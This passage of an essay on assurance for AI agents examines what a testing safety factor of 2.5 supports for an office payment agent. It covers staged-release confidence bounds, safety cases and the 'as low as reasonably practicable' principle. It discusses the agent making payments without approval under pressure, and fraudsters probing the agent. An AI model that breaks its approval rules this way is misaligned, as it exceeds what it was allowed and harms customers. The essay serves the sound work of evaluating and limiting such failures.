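| Probability claim | It fails in at most 0.1% of requests | Only for requests like those in enough clean tests |
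| Conditional claim | It keeps the rule if neither estimate is off by as much as 43% | Yes |
| Decision policy | Release with these tests and limits is better than the alternatives | Yes, if the possible losses are small |
| Revisable convention | We use 2.5 until our records suggest a better number | Yes, if errors are visible and affordable |

No engineering safety factor guarantees safety. The aircraft factor of 1.5 didn't prevent the loss of the Boeing 707 near Gotemba, but nobody concludes from this that the factor is indefensible. Guarantees usually come from design. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. Similarly, an office agent without access to the bank account can't pay anyone, whatever its onset level is.

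A probability claim depends on both enough test runs without failures and an assumption linking test conditions to actual use, so the sceptic's doubts about such assumptions apply fully to it.

A conditional claim can be true even if nobody knows whether its conditions hold, which makes such claims easy to abuse. For example, "the agent will keep its rules unless it meets more pressure than it can withstand" is always true, but it doesn't help a customer. A useful conditional claim has conditions that somebody can check, at least in part.

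To defend a decision policy, the firm only has to compare its options. It might accept a margin that doesn't cover every situation because the alternative is an older tool that fails more often. A convention requires even less evidence at the start, but it deserves trust only if people record failures and change the margin in response.

A sceptic could reply that when a failure would be catastrophic, only a guarantee or something very close to it is good enough. This is a reasonable judgement about the stakes, but it isn't a fact about testing. It supports the narrower conclusion that a finite testing margin can't by itself justify releasing a system that could cause a catastrophe.

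### Staged release

Staged release, in which a developer expands only after trouble-free use, can extend a margin's support gradually. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast this can go. They start with a prior probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all, and make the most pessimistic assumption about how often it fails otherwise. After n requests without a failure, the confidence that the next m will also be clean is at least the lowest value, over all failure rates q, of:

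[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

The table applies their results to the office agent after 1,000 clean requests.

| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Further requests covered with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 7% | 40 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 92% | 5,000 |
| 95% | 100,000 |

The extensions are modest unless the firm was already confident. In the last row, the firm ends up about as confident as it began, so the clean requests added almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues also doubt that a complex machine-learning system is likely to be entirely free of faults. They find this more plausible for a simple safety monitor, so the firm could justify 92% more easily for the payment software than for the agent.

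The developer would have to limit growth, because adding offices would use up the extension quickly. Ten offices with 100 difficult requests a year each would produce the 1,000 clean requests in one year. With a prior confidence of 92%, the extension would cover the next 5,000 requests, which would last those ten offices five years. If the developer expanded to 1,000 offices, the same 5,000 requests would last about 18 days.

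The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and that someone notices every failure. A single failure removes all the accumulated confidence, because it proves that the system has a fault.

Some failures are particularly hard to catch this way:

- **Rare failures.** An agent that fails once in 100,000 requests has a 99% chance of completing the first 1,000 without a failure. With 1,000 offices, it would have a 63% chance of failing at least once a year.
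- **Delayed failures.** If only the annual audit reveals an unapproved payment, 18 clean days provide little reassurance. Fraudsters may also ignore an agent in ten offices and study it once thousands of firms use it.
- **Irreversible failures.** The developer learns from a failure only after it has happened. Customers can recover from a wrong payment of $500, but nobody can make leaked information secret again.

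*SCSC Talk* (2022), a seminar presentation on autonomous vehicles, argues that relying on a clean record in early use exposes the public to undue risk, even when the system is "probably perfect". It says phased releases of updates have the same problem. The objection is convincing for cars, because other road users never agreed to take part in the trial. It is weaker for the office agent, whose customers can accept a 5% risk of a small loss. The talk suggests expanding use on the basis of a safety case rather than the test record alone.

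### Safety cases and "as low as reasonably practicable"

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's version, requires developers to state every doubt about the argument and either refute it or accept it as a remaining risk. They must also check whether their evidence supports rival claims equally well. The test results for agents A and B would fail this check because they fit both agents.

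Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument finished only when the people making it cannot think of any new information that would change their judgement. The system may still fail sometimes, because the argument may be about a failure rate. But for a general-purpose agent, it is easy to think of such information, for example a new kind of pressure, so the developer would have to narrow the claim.

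Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the existing work on safety cases for frontier AI for mostly arguing that a finished model is safe to deploy because testers found no problem, and for saying too little about decisions before and after that point. They want developers to remove hazards where possible, reduce the others, and record who accepts the remaining risk. Experience in aviation supports starting early. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, failures of modern aircraft have come from mistakes in the safety requirements, not from software that failed to meet them. Similarly, an office agent could pass every test of the approval rule and still cause losses because nobody wrote a rule about changed bank details.

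Feakins and colleagues point to the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner of a risk stop reducing it when further measures would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Suppose a firm could spend $2,000 on payment software that requires a second signature, and that this would prevent $20,000 of expected losses a year. The firm should install it. Retraining the agent until its factor reaches 4 might cost $300,000 and prevent another $1,000. The firm could decline even if its estimate of the benefit were a hundred times too low. It can therefore use the principle to decide clear cases without precise probabilities, but not close ones.

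The principle works less well for catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity infinite, and they suggest that the principle eases this problem. But if the harm counts as infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth any finite cost, and the developer could never stop testing. The principle helps only after somebody has put a finite value on the harm, which is the judgement people disagree about.

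Developers can sometimes avoid an absolute standard by comparing systems. Lee and colleagues include such arguments in their templates for AI safety cases, which developers would update as their systems change. The firm might show that the agent makes no more unapproved payments than its clerks do. This is a sensible test if the agent's mistakes are similar in size to a clerk's. Developers should keep the original clerks as the baseline. If they compared each version only with the previous one and accepted a 10% increase in failures each time, the fifth update would fail about 61% more often than the original version.

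Any of these arguments is more credible if somebody else checks it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that claims should be open to audit, and that the standard of evidence should be stricter when the potential harms are more severe and less reversible. In its pilot review of ten alignment papers, none cited independent verification of its central claim. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but even the upper end of the uncertainty interval puts the share of papers citing such verification at 28%.

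### What the factor of 2.5 supports

Suppose the firm defines the office agent's onset level as the lowest pressure at which it pays without approval in more than one request in 1,000. The strongest claim that the factor of 2.5 supports is then:

*The agent will pay without approval in at most one request in 1,000, provided that the real pressure is less than 43% above 4 and the real onset level is less than 43% below 10.*

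Both limits are at about 5.7, as in the info-gap analysis. The firm also needs reasons to believe that the two conditions hold. The interviews support the condition about pressure only if:

- the customer uses the agent for the same work as the firms in the interviews
- software enforces the caps on amounts, deadlines and task length
- different people would rate the customer's disputes similarly on the developer's scale, including those that a fraudster starts

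The tests support the condition about the onset level only if:

- the customer uses the tested version, with the same instructions, tools and permissions
- the tests included every kind and combination of pressure that occurs in the office
- the testers tried enough different situations, about 3,000 without a failure at each level they rely on
- the agent has no weak spot at a level between those they tried
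- the testers noticed every failure
- the agent behaves in the office as it did in the tests

The firm can check some of these easily. Software can confirm the model version and the caps, and an auditor can count the test situations and read a few months of correspondence to look for disputes above 5.7. The developer could describe typical disputes at 4 and 5.7 so that customers can compare their own with them instead of depending on the numbers. It is much harder to establish that the agent behaves the same in tests and in use, and nobody can confirm that the list of pressures is complete.

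The claim therefore has no overall probability. The firm could still reasonably release the agent to ten consenting customers, with a $500 limit per payment and a limit on the daily total, and watch for violations. For transfers that could bankrupt a customer, the firm should rely on the second-signature software instead of this claim.
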